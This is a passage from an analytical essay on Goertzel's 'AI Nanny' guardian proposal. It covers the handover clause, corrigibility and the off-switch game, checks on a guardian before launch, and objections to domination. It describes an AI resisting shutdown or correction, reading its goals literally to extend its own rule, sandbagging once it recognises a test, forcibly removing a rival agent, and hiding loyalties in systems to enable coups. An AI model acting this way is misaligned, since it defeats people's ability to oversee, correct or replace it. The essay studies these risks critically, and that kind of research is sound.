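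The builders of a machine that doesn't redesign itself avoid one hard task. But they must still specify what it should do and make sure that it does it, and they would be giving it control of the world's robots. The fourth premise is true if most of the difficulty lies in self-modification, but close to false if it lies in specifying the goals.

Goertzel weakened his own position in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). He doubts that a superintelligence could have the goal of rearranging every molecule in the universe into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, he says, so real intelligent systems may run partly on unconscious processes and may naturally drift from some goals towards others. He expects them to drift away from stupid goals, though he admits he has no rigorous argument for this. But the Nanny is supposed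 to hold to an explicit list of goals for 200 years. He could reply that these goals would last because they are sensible, but the builders would then be relying on the machine to agree with them about which goals are sensible.

Chalmers grants that a Nanny may be feasible but raises a problem of timing. A Nanny must be much harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, because it needs everything the ordinary AI needs and a great deal more. He expects that by the time it was ready, somebody would have an ordinary AI one level higher, and the Nanny would be obsolete. This could be true even if Goertzel's fourth premise is also true, because the Nanny might be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence and still arrive too late.

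For example, suppose an ordinary AI advanced enough to be made into a Nanny appears in 2040, the conversion takes five years, and the best ordinary AI gains a level every two years. The Nanny would then be two levels behind when it was switched on. Goertzel's comparison with a room full of chimpanzees would not solve this problem, because it assumes that the Nanny is already in charge and smarter than anything else. Chalmers thinks a worldwide project with far more resources than any other might solve it, but he doubts that countries could coordinate one. A single breakaway project could make the outcome worse than if nobody had tried to build a Nanny. He still says the idea deserves serious consideration.

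### Government, secret overrides and odiousness

Goertzel says a Nanny would "sort of" require a world government. Unless one party installed it alone, the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now. He thinks the world is moving unevenly towards greater unity, and that leaders will cooperate more easily once they see how great the risks are.

Turchin and colleagues think a united world government is unlikely to appear peacefully under present conditions. They suggest most countries might give up their sovereignty after a frightening accident, such as a computer virus that used some machine learning and wrecked infrastructure worldwide. Otherwise, a large coalition might form peacefully and compel the remaining "rogue states" to join. They think acting unilaterally is intrinsically risky. An AI that shut down another country's AI programme might be committing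 an act of war, and that country might launch a nuclear strike to stop anyone from building such an AI. They recall the strategist Herman Kahn's remark that building a bomb able to kill everyone could be more provocative than a nuclear attack.

Another worry is that the builders would secretly program the Nanny to obey them alone. Goertzel answers that this would put them in danger, since anyone who suspected it might capture and torture them for the password. But that danger gives them as much reason to hide an override well as to leave it out. His better answer is that an open, international and democratic project would make such a trick less likely. Goertzel and Pitt add that secret projects are no safer, because outsiders can seize them by force and members can defect.

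But openness makes the timing problem worse. If everyone can read the Nanny's code, a breakaway group can copy the parts that make it intelligent, leave out the parts that make it a nanny, and finish first. Goertzel and Pitt recognise that malicious groups could adapt an open AGI project in this way, and say that nobody can rigorously weigh the dangers of openness against those of secrecy. Keeping the project secret would make it harder to overtake, but would give others reason to distrust it.

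Someone might also notice a fatal flaw just after the machine had taken control, when it was too late to undo the mistake. Goertzel's whole reply is "Oops." He at least admits the danger, and he says elsewhere that people should get a feel for the system before giving it much power.

Goertzel answers the complaint that the idea is odious by asking for an alternative that is less odious and still moderately realistic. This is a fair challenge to people who would rather do nothing, but the answer depends on which alternatives are considered. He compares the Nanny with voluntary restraint, friendly superintelligence and the replacement of humanity. A weaker machine that did only the policing might be less odious than any of them.

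### Weaker nannies

A reader in the LessWrong discussion also anticipated this idea, observing that anybody who controlled all those robots and building systems would need only mildly intelligent software to do a lot of good. Turchin and colleagues develop it by describing four levels of AI Nanny, of which Goertzel's is the highest. They class his version as superintelligence and think it would be just as hard to control as any other strong AI.

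The simplest version is a worldwide surveillance system with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. It would be the easiest to understand and switch off. But it would not cure diseases or end scarcity, so people would lose the benefits meant to make the wait bearable. It would also recognise only the kinds of danger its designers had thought of.

A more capable version would rely on stored knowledge. An international project on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider would build a huge neural network containing recorded solutions, models of the world and live surveillance data. Turchin and colleagues think its many opaque parts would prevent it from improving itself, and its size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. This design gives up the explicit, readable goals that Goertzel relied on. If the network is too opaque to improve itself, its human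 supervisors will probably find it hard to inspect too.

"AI police" would be a network of narrow AIs, each limited to certain tasks, that watched for self-improving AI and other dangers. No single program would have the general intelligence to form plans of its own. However, a person or government would have to direct the network, and would hold much of the power that Goertzel meant to give to the AI Nanny.

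A human mind copied onto a computer could take the place of the huge neural network. Turchin and colleagues imagine this upload as an "AI king" that would run on fast hardware and think at many times normal speed. Its mission would be to prevent the creation of other AIs. Its values would be human from the start, so nobody would have to write them down. But Goertzel's best reply to the fear of tyranny was that power corrupts people and not necessarily machines. That reply doesn't cover an upload, which is a person. A 200-year reign at a hundred times normal speed would feel to the king like 20,000 years. Turchin and colleagues admit the idea would be controversial on technical, political and moral grounds.

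In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin argues that a human-based system would be less risky because it would differ less from the people it governed. Because the technology for copying minds lags behind other AI, he thinks the most plausible versions are a working model of a human mind or a group of people equipped with narrow AI. Such a group would be much like an ordinary government with far more powerful tools, and it would have the usual problems of governments.

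All these versions make the nanny easier to control but less able to gain power over the world. A superpower might use narrow AI to take that power by force. Turchin and colleagues mention software that plans nuclear wars so well that its owner could strike with little chance of retaliation. Installing a weaker nanny could therefore be far more dangerous, even if the nanny would be safer once it was running.

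### A guardian for the Long Reflection

Goertzel wanted time for people to find out what kind of Singularity they wanted, and *Nanny AI* lists reflection about human values among the things a delay would allow. In a model combining the AI Nanny with the Long Reflection, an AI guardian would enforce the pause while humans reflected.

Each proposal would provide something the other lacks. Stocker objected that rivals would break the Long Reflection's pause for fear that others would settle space first. In the earlier example, a group valued a completed reflection at 100, leaving early at 60 and being beaten at 0. If a guardian stops nine out of ten departures, and a group that it stops gets nothing, leaving early is worth only 6. With twenty groups that are each 97 per cent likely to keep the pause, the chance that none of the other nineteen leaves rises from about 56 per cent to about 94 per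 cent, so waiting becomes much better than leaving. The Long Reflection would give the guardian's term a purpose and a way to judge whether people had used the time well.

Combining the two models would require changes to Goertzel's list of goals. A guardian for the Long Reflection would also have to block irreversible steps that threatened nobody, such as a peaceful settlement around another star, and it might have to delay the end of involuntary death. It would need a rule against influencing the debate, because a machine that had ended disease and could talk to everybody at once might settle moral questions just by mentioning its opinion.

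| | Long Reflection | AI Nanny | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power | Humanity, through institutions not yet specified | The machine | The machine enforces the limits; people decide the aims |
| What is forbidden | Irreversible steps, such as settling other stars | Technologies that threaten the machine's ability to achieve its goals | Both |
| What ends the period | Lasting consensus or the best available compromise | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Either a result or a deadline, as the designers choose |

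The two timetables are hard to combine. A reflection of ten thousand years would take fifty of Goertzel's terms in a row, which is hard to reconcile with his premise that a very long constraint is undesirable. Ord's few centuries would take two or three terms. With a fixed deadline, the guardian might have to hand over power while people still disagreed about what its successor should do. If the guardian stayed until people reached a result, someone would have to decide what counted as a result, and the guardian would have to accept that decision.

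## Would an AI guardian hand power back?

Goertzel's handover clause would have the Nanny pass power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, not return it to anybody who had held it before. Goertzel hopes that by then people would know what kind of Singularity they wanted and how to start it, but the handover does not depend on that. The clause also does not require the successor to be safe or chosen by people.

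### What the clause requires

"Within 200 years" would allow a handover in any year up to the deadline. The encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI* paraphrases the clause as yielding control at a predetermined time, which is stricter. Goertzel goes further when he answers Omohundro's argument about AI and power, writing that the Nanny's goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for 200 years. That goal is not on his list of seven, and it turns the deadline into a minimum term. A Nanny with that goal could not step down in year 20, as the original wording allows, and would have a duty to resist anyone who tried to replace it in year 199.

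The clause also conflicts with the ban on technologies that threaten the Nanny's work. The Nanny can't hand over to a smarter AI until somebody builds one, and a smarter AI is the clearest example of a technology that could threaten that work. Suppose a laboratory starts training one in year 150. The Nanny may never have a successor if it stops the project, but letting the project continue would allow what the Nanny was built to prevent.

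The Nanny could keep the ban and still hand over to a successor if it exempted a single licensed project. It would then choose who designed the next ruler of the world. To choose well, it would have to know which designs were safe, which is the problem it was supposed to give people time to solve. People could instead do only theoretical work until the last year and then build the successor, but the successor would take over the world almost untested.

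The Nanny could also build the successor itself. Goertzel's list restrains it from rapidly changing its own intelligence but not from making a second machine. A copy that was 1 per cent cleverer, with the same goals but no handover clause, would meet the wording of the Nanny's own clause. A Nanny that cared about the clause's purpose would not build such a copy, but one that cared only about its goals as written might, unless it expected a strong majority of people to object.

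The Nanny must also resist changes to its goals while staying open to the suggestion that it has misread them. These requirements can be consistent, since a judge can admit to misreading a law without rewriting it, but the Nanny has to tell a correction from an attempt to change its goals. Suppose it forbids mountaineering under its mandate to help abolish involuntary death, because climbers do not consent to falling. The climbers protest that it has misunderstood the mandate. The Nanny should listen if it judges the protest to be a correction, and refuse if it judges it to be an attempt to weaken its goals. It would have to make that judgment using its present understanding of the goal, which is what the climbers dispute.

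### Year 20, year 200 and the day after launch

If people worked out how to build a safe superintelligence after only 20 years, Goertzel would have them wait the remaining 180 years. At the rate Ord estimates, that delay would put about 0.000004 per cent of the reachable universe out of humanity's reach. If the Nanny had a 1 per cent chance per century of going permanently wrong, the wait would add about 1.8 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, roughly 500,000 times the percentage lost through delay.

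Waiting still has some value, because the answer found in year 20 might be wrong. A fixed term prevents the Nanny from handing over early because of an impressive but mistaken proof. Suppose the answer has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fatal error, and each decade of checking halves that chance. Each decade under the Nanny adds a risk of 0.1 per cent. The sixth decade of checking would lower the chance of error from about 0.31 to 0.16 per cent, which outweighs the added risk, but the seventh would lower it by less than 0.1 percentage points. On these made-up figures, the best time to hand over is around year 80, so Goertzel is right that the Nanny should wait, but he asks it to wait too long.

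It is less clear how the clause would work if nobody had an answer by year 200. The Nanny would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI whether or not anyone knew how to make one safe. If it had blocked every such AI, it would have no successor and would have to break the clause or build one in a hurry. Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again, perhaps with a more sophisticated condition for giving up power. Either humans or the Nanny might have devised that condition, and if the Nanny had, it would be setting the terms of its own removal.

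A relaunch also assumes that people can still launch an AI. By year 200, an obedient Nanny would have handed control of the world to another AI, which would have to agree to the relaunch. If the Nanny stayed on instead, it would be dropping one of its preprogrammed goals, despite what is meant to be a strong inhibition against doing so. Humanity would be relying on it to drop the one goal that limits its power but keep the others.

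The worst of Goertzel's cases is that somebody notices a fatal flaw just after launch, and his only answer was "Oops". His list contains no off switch. The Nanny would listen to suggestions that it had misread its goals, but that might not help if it had read them correctly and the goals themselves were flawed. It would also avoid actions that a strong majority would oppose. To use that rule to shut it down, the person who noticed the flaw would have to convince most of humanity, and the Nanny would have to count refusing to shut down as an action.

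### Why a machine with goals resists correction

*Corrigibility* means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it. In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a machine would let them. Omohundro argued that an AI could have a reason to resist even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, which some people had denied. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, illustrates Omohundro's argument with a robot sent for coffee, which can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

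Suppose a guardian values finishing its work at 100 and sees a 5 per cent chance that people will switch it off first. Disabling the switch is worth 5 to it, so even without a fear of death it will do so unless the effort outweighs that gain. It would have the same reason to resist reprogramming, so Goertzel's inhibition against changing goals only strengthens a tendency the machine would probably have anyway.

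*Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Yudkowsky, tried to remove the tendency to resist shutdown. It proposed giving an AI one goal for normal operation and another for shutdown, plus a bonus so that the AI expected to do equally well whether or not anyone pressed the off switch. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this achieves indifference at best. An indifferent guardian would not try to keep people away from the switch, but it would not put any effort into repairing it either. Over 200 years, the switch could stop working as a result.

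The philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024). He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, neither causes nor prevents the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to influence the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more. This is a problem for long-term guardians, because an impatient one would neglect the distant future it was supposed to protect. Suppose a guardian values its work at 1 a year. If it gives each year nine-tenths of the weight of the year before, its whole 200-year term is worth about 10 to it. If it weighs every year equally, the term is worth 200, and it would sacrifice up to 20 times as much to avoid being switched off at the start.

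As a remedy, Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier or later, but to have preferences among outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Such a guardian would work hard throughout its term but would not give up anything to lengthen or shorten it, so people would still have to recognize when the term should end and press the shutdown button.

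### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues look for an AI that prefers to keep its off switch, which would be better than one that is merely indifferent to it. In their game, the AI is trying to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or defer by announcing its plan and letting the human either approve it or switch the AI off.

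Suppose the AI's plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 8, or −2, and switching off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human would approve the plan if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, and is the AI's best option. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI never loses by deferring to such a human, however confident it is in its plan, because the human would stop only a bad plan.

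Real people make mistakes, which waste some good plans and let some bad ones through. If the human judges wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*. This is better than switching off as long as *e* is below about 43 per cent, so an unsure AI will defer even to a very poor judge. But if the AI is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so deferring is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

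| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which it stops deferring | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% | Acts |

A guardian might plan to stay in power for another term. If it was 99 per cent sure that this was best for humanity, it would let people decide only if it thought they got such questions wrong less than one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which would be foolish to give its passenger an off switch. Goertzel's comparison of the guardian to a person supervising a room full of chimps puts humanity in the toddler's position. The guardian might refuse to let even intelligent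 people decide, because a machine that watched the whole world would know a great deal that they didn't, and an uninformed veto would look to it much like an irrational one.

The paper also considers people who are more careful when more is at stake. Suppose they wrongly veto 12 per cent of good plans but wrongly approve only 2 per cent of bad ones. For the AI that is 99 per cent sure, deferring is worth about 8.7, still less than the 9.7 it expects from acting alone. It would overrule people who could catch 98 per cent of its disasters, because it thinks disasters are rare and expects to lose more from vetoes of good plans.

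Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give a formula for an AI whose beliefs about a plan's value follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring is *σ*² × *r* − |*μ*| × *c*, where *r* measures how much more likely the human is to approve as the plan gets better, and *c* is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. The first term grows with the AI's uncertainty. The second is what the AI would expect to lose if the off switch were triggered at random. If the human's choices tell the AI nothing about whether the plan is good, *r* is zero and the AI gains nothing by deferring.

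Later theory has made the model more general without removing this problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the encounter as a game in which one player must draw inferences from another's behaviour. It repeats the warning that an AI has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what people want and knows they are irrational.

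The obvious remedy is to keep the guardian uncertain about its goals. Goertzel's Nanny is poorly suited to this because it has an explicit list of goals, and only the instruction to stay open-minded gives it any reason to question them. Its designers could instead tell it to do what people want from a guardian and to treat the list as evidence of what that is. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an AI with more doubt than the evidence warrants produces less value. The loss is steeper when the AI has more actions to choose from, and a guardian running robot factories and hospitals across the world would have an enormous number.

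A guardian would also be hard to keep in doubt for 200 years, since it would constantly be learning about people. In the game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about what is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an AI with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. Worldwide surveillance would give the guardian an excellent source of this kind. The guardian would probably become less willing to defer as it learned more, and so be least willing at the end of its term, when the handover was due.

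### Checking before launch

These results concern idealised machines, and a real guardian might be more likely to hand power back. People would want to know whether it would before giving it control of the world. The best evidence about how well anyone can check this comes from the companies that build today's most capable models and the outsiders who review their work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that it is very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment affecting everything it does that the company has failed to notice. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's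 Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

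People can tolerate some doubt about the aims of a machine that is too weak to seize power. A guardian has to be strong enough to hold power, so the main reason for reassurance disappears. Even for present models, that reassurance may not last. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for that kind of risk.

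One of Anthropic's experiments resembled the situation of a guardian with a successor waiting. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news article, Anthropic put several Claude agents in a shared workspace, where they competed for resources and good ratings. An agent running on the model Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival. This shows that a model can remove a competitor without being told to value its own survival. It doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use, because Anthropic had designed the conditions to bring out bad behaviour.

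A model may also behave well because it knows it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, and could deliberately underperform to improve their chances of deployment or to reduce monitoring. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks. She says there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Goertzel's clause would need a limit on that risk that held for two centuries, but Cotra says it is hard to set one confidently even a few months ahead.

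People could also rehearse the handover by giving the Nanny control of one city for a year, taking control back, and repeating this many times. If it gave up power in all of 60 rehearsals, they could be 95 per cent confident that its chance of refusing was below about 5 per cent, but only if the real handover were like the rehearsals. A machine as clever as Goertzel's would know that the rest of the world could overpower it during a rehearsal, but that nobody could at the end of its real term.

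## Objections to putting one system in charge

Even if the rehearsals correctly showed that the guardian is benevolent, does what its designers intended, and will step down on the agreed date, its rule could still wrong people simply because of the power it would have over them. A small group might also use it to rule, and nobody would be well placed to catch its mistakes.

### The pets of a kind owner

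In *Freedom, AI and God*, Morgan Luck (2024) recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's remark that if people are lucky, machines might decide to keep them as pets. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak thought people would want to be the family pet. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2023 that this would be a disaster even if the machines were kind. People would be free only while the machines allowed it, just as a dog has the run of the house only while its owner allows it.

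Sparrow takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, a leading defender of *republicanism*, a political tradition that dates back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. For Pettit, one agent *dominates* another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other can make, even if it never does. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say anything at election time. The worker has latitude but still needs the employer's permission, so Pettit doesn't count this as liberty.

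Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when nothing checks it, so even a ruler who always acts well can have arbitrary power. Interference includes penalizing an option, lying about it and threatening to remove it, as well as using force. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's image of a free person as someone with open doors and no doorkeeper who could easily shut them. Goertzel's AI Nanny would literally be a doorkeeper, since it would be connected to the world's building systems.

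Luck sets out Sparrow's argument in numbered premises. With its supporting steps included, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should want nothing to dominate them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligence could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. Therefore people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

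Sparrow defends the fourth premise against the objection that a friendly machine could ask people what they wanted before it acted. He answers that a government must do more than listen. Citizens must be able to stop it when its reasons fail to convince them and, as a last resort, to overthrow it. He doubts that people could overthrow a superintelligence. His argument also applies to the Nanny, which would be less intelligent but would control an army of robots, because domination depends on power, whatever its source.

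The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. He is better off, but it would be odd to say he is becoming free. Republicans would rather reduce the master's power than improve his character, and in these terms alignment research is an attempt to improve the master's character.

### The comparison with God

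Luck replies that if Sparrow's argument works against a friendly superintelligence, it also works against God. He uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore, Swinburne argues, perfectly good. Such a being could interfere in anybody's choices, and nobody could remove it from power. It would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which requires that people be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, even if they believe that God does.

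Luck finds no difference between God and the machine that would avoid this result. He accepts that both would dominate us, and rejects the first premise, that people should want to be free, if "free" means completely free. He imagines a future in which a friendly superintelligence helps people transform themselves. They grow decadent and fearful, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might one day threaten their luxury. If the machine can't act against human interests, humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life, but if it can, it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the machine in it dominates humanity. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have while a well-motivated power can still interfere for the right reasons.

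Luck uses the everyday example of parenting to show that domination is sometimes permissible. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that parents should be able to dominate their children, because removing that power altogether would also remove the care and intimacy that children need. Luck does not claim that adults are like children.

This defeats Sparrow's conclusion, but not his complaint about lost freedom. If "people should want to be free" means that freedom is one good among several, the premise is true, but it follows only that we would lose something valuable under a friendly superintelligence. If it means that freedom outweighs everything else, the conclusion follows, but Luck's story is a good reason to reject the premise. Luck himself accepts that people would lose freedom, and he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to take it.

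His story also depends on nobody else being able to stop the war. If people can still check one another, police who answer to the public can prevent atrocities without dominating anyone. Gheaus also wants the least dominating form of child-rearing that works. By the same standard, a narrow network of AI police would be better than Goertzel's Nanny if the network could prevent the same disasters.

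Pettit's paper answers a critic, Niko Kolodny, whose view gives less reason to object to rule by a machine. Kolodny thinks the more serious complaint is *subordination*, which means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. Only individual human beings can stand in that relation, so people under an AI guardian might remain one another's equals, as they would not under a human dictator. Kolodny allows that subjection to an "alien power" may be objectionable too. But if people knew that one person gave the guardian its orders, they might well be subordinate to that person.

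### Would a veto or a deadline help?

Republican political theorists disagree about what makes power non-arbitrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think it only has to be reliably controlled by effective rules or goals that everyone concerned knows. Goertzel's Nanny does fairly well by this standard, because it would have an explicit list of goals that anyone could read. But the Nanny would interpret the list itself, and nothing outside the machine would enforce it.

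Other republicans think the people subject to a power must control it themselves. Goertzel's rule about majorities doesn't give them that control, because nobody votes and the Nanny only avoids what it predicts a strong majority would oppose. A slave owner who avoided doing anything his slaves would hate would be following a similar rule. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Pettit's distinction between escaping interference because the powerful happen to like you and being more or less invulnerable to them. If a guardian never interferes, people may be unable to tell which of the two describes their situation.

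A real vote, with some way to enforce the result, would give people some control, though how much would depend on the threshold. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the guardian could still carry out a plan that five billion people in a world of eight billion had voted against.

A lower threshold would give majorities more power, which creates another problem. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that Simpson misunderstands what republicans require. Whoever is right about ordinary states, Simpson's worry is serious for the Nanny, because Goertzel's list contains no rights that one person could invoke against everyone else. A bill of rights and independent courts would help, but only if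 the guardian had to obey them.

The Nanny's 200-year term would limit how long it dominated humanity, but would not change what that domination was like in the meantime. In an example from Pettit, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob's power over her is not arbitrary, because he holds it on her instructions and must answer to her. The Nanny's term differs from this notice period because Andrea can give notice whenever she likes, but nobody could bring the Nanny's deadline forward. Andrea also gets her own keys back, whereas the Nanny would pass its power over humanity to another AI.

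Tony Rost (2026) describes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* how the Roman Senate could appoint a dictator in an emergency for at most six months, to preserve the constitution and not to alter it. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. The AI Nanny's term would be 200 years, 400 times the Roman limit. Rost thinks the Roman arrangement worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to resign, and would have suffered if he had refused. An AI guardian would meet none of these conditions unless its designers found substitutes for them.

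Limiting the guardian's powers may help more than limiting how long it holds them. Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. A machine that could only shut down laboratories making dangerous viruses would have unchecked power over that activity, but most people could still live without fearing it or deferring to it. Giving the Nanny a worldwide army and asking it to use the army sparingly would not achieve this.

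Effective human control might also wrong the AI. *The Veto Variable* points out that a veto people can use at any time, for any reason, is arbitrary power over the AI. If the AI can be harmed by domination, Sparrow's objection on behalf of humans applies to it too.

### Who agreed to it?

Even a ruler who benefits people needs some right to rule them. The political philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone should be in charge because they know best. A dietitian may know what you should eat, but that doesn't entitle her to decide what you eat. Rost finds a similar distinction in a 2016 Wisconsin case about software that predicted whether offenders would reoffend. The state's supreme court allowed judges to consult the software but not to let it determine sentences.

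Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority offers the guardian a better defence. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't have to understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its record. Legislators can judge a central bank's record by comparing inflation with the target, and they can replace the bank's leaders. A guardian's record would be much harder to judge. Suppose it announces that it stopped 400 attempts to make a plague last year. If it also runs the surveillance system, people have only its word that the attempts happened or that any would have succeeded.

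Publishing the guardian's reasons might not be enough. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't yet inspect from reasoning that no human mind could follow. Better tools might make the first kind inspectable. But if the guardian is useful because it thinks in ways that people can't, forcing it to give reasons they can follow might remove the advantage that justified appointing it.

The AI Nanny might also lack people's consent. If one party installed it without asking others, hardly anyone would have agreed to it. If powerful governments installed it together, most people would have agreed only through their governments, which many of them did not choose.

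People born later would have had no say in putting the system in charge. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that one generation has no right to bind the next, and calculated from mortality tables that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. By his rule, a 200-year Nanny would need fresh approval ten times. If it ended involuntary death, many of its founders might still be alive after 200 years, alongside billions of people who had never been asked to approve it.

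The objection that future people have not consented to a guardian also applies to leaving the world without one. A child born after an engineered plague never agreed to the liberties that made the plague possible. No arrangement can get the consent of people who do not exist yet, but some let them change what they inherit. Ord's constitution for humanity, which later generations could amend, gives them more of that ability than a machine that must resist changes to its goals.

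Goertzel defends the Nanny the way he would defend government, as odious but better than rule by armed gangs. The comparison is partly fair, because few people have ever consented to their government and most still need one. But citizens can vote a government out. If it bans elections, soldiers can refuse its orders, clerks can work slowly, and families can move abroad. A worldwide guardian with its own robots would not need anyone's cooperation, and people would have nowhere to go outside its control. Goertzel also quotes Winston Churchill's remark that democracy is the worst form of government apart from all the others. But democracy's main advantage over the others is that people can dismiss their rulers, which they could not do under the Nanny.

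Even real consent to a guardian might not cover what it later became, since people might agree to each new power without ever agreeing to the total. Rost's model is a superintelligence with a limited mandate, a human override and regular votes on whether to keep it. He describes three ways the mandate could grow. Legislatures might give the guardian more tasks because it had done the earlier ones well. It might exceed its powers in a crisis, and people might approve afterwards because the action had worked. And the boundaries between tasks are vague, so a guardian with authority over pandemics could find reasons to regulate farming, travel and housing.

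### Who gives the orders?

A guardian that does exactly what it is told is only as good as the people who instruct it. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power, even in an established democracy.

Coups have always needed the help of many people. If a plot requires a thousand officers, each with a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is about one in 23,000. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

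Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Heads of state or generals could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military robots, so that the robots pass every security test and carry out a coup once the army deploys them. Or a few officials could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could resist them.

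Some researchers recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse of their systems, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also recommend that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

A project to build a guardian could adopt rules and audits before launch. But sharing capabilities and using several suppliers protect people because no single system is in control, and a guardian that works as planned removes that protection. Its builders could partly compensate by building it from rival suppliers' components, which would have to agree before it used force. If one supplier could overrule the others in an emergency, however, a plotter would only have to capture that supplier and declare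 an emergency.

The open and democratic project that Goertzel wanted would make it harder to hide an override, but it wouldn't settle whom the machine should openly obey. If the machine obeyed a small committee, whoever controlled the committee would control the world. Plotters couldn't command a machine that obeyed nobody, but Sparrow's complaint would apply to it most strongly. The safest guardian would answer to many people under rules that none of them could change alone, which would make it much more like a constitutional government than the machine Goertzel describes.

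### Nobody to catch a mistake

A benevolent and obedient AI could still make mistakes. In the 1480s the king of Portugal refused to pay for Christopher Columbus's proposed voyage west to Asia, so Columbus took the idea to Spain, which eventually agreed. China had one emperor, and when the court ended Admiral Zheng He's great voyages in the 1430s, no rival Chinese ruler could continue them. Historians often use this contrast to argue that many centres of power are better than one, because a good idea can go ahead if just one of them accepts it.

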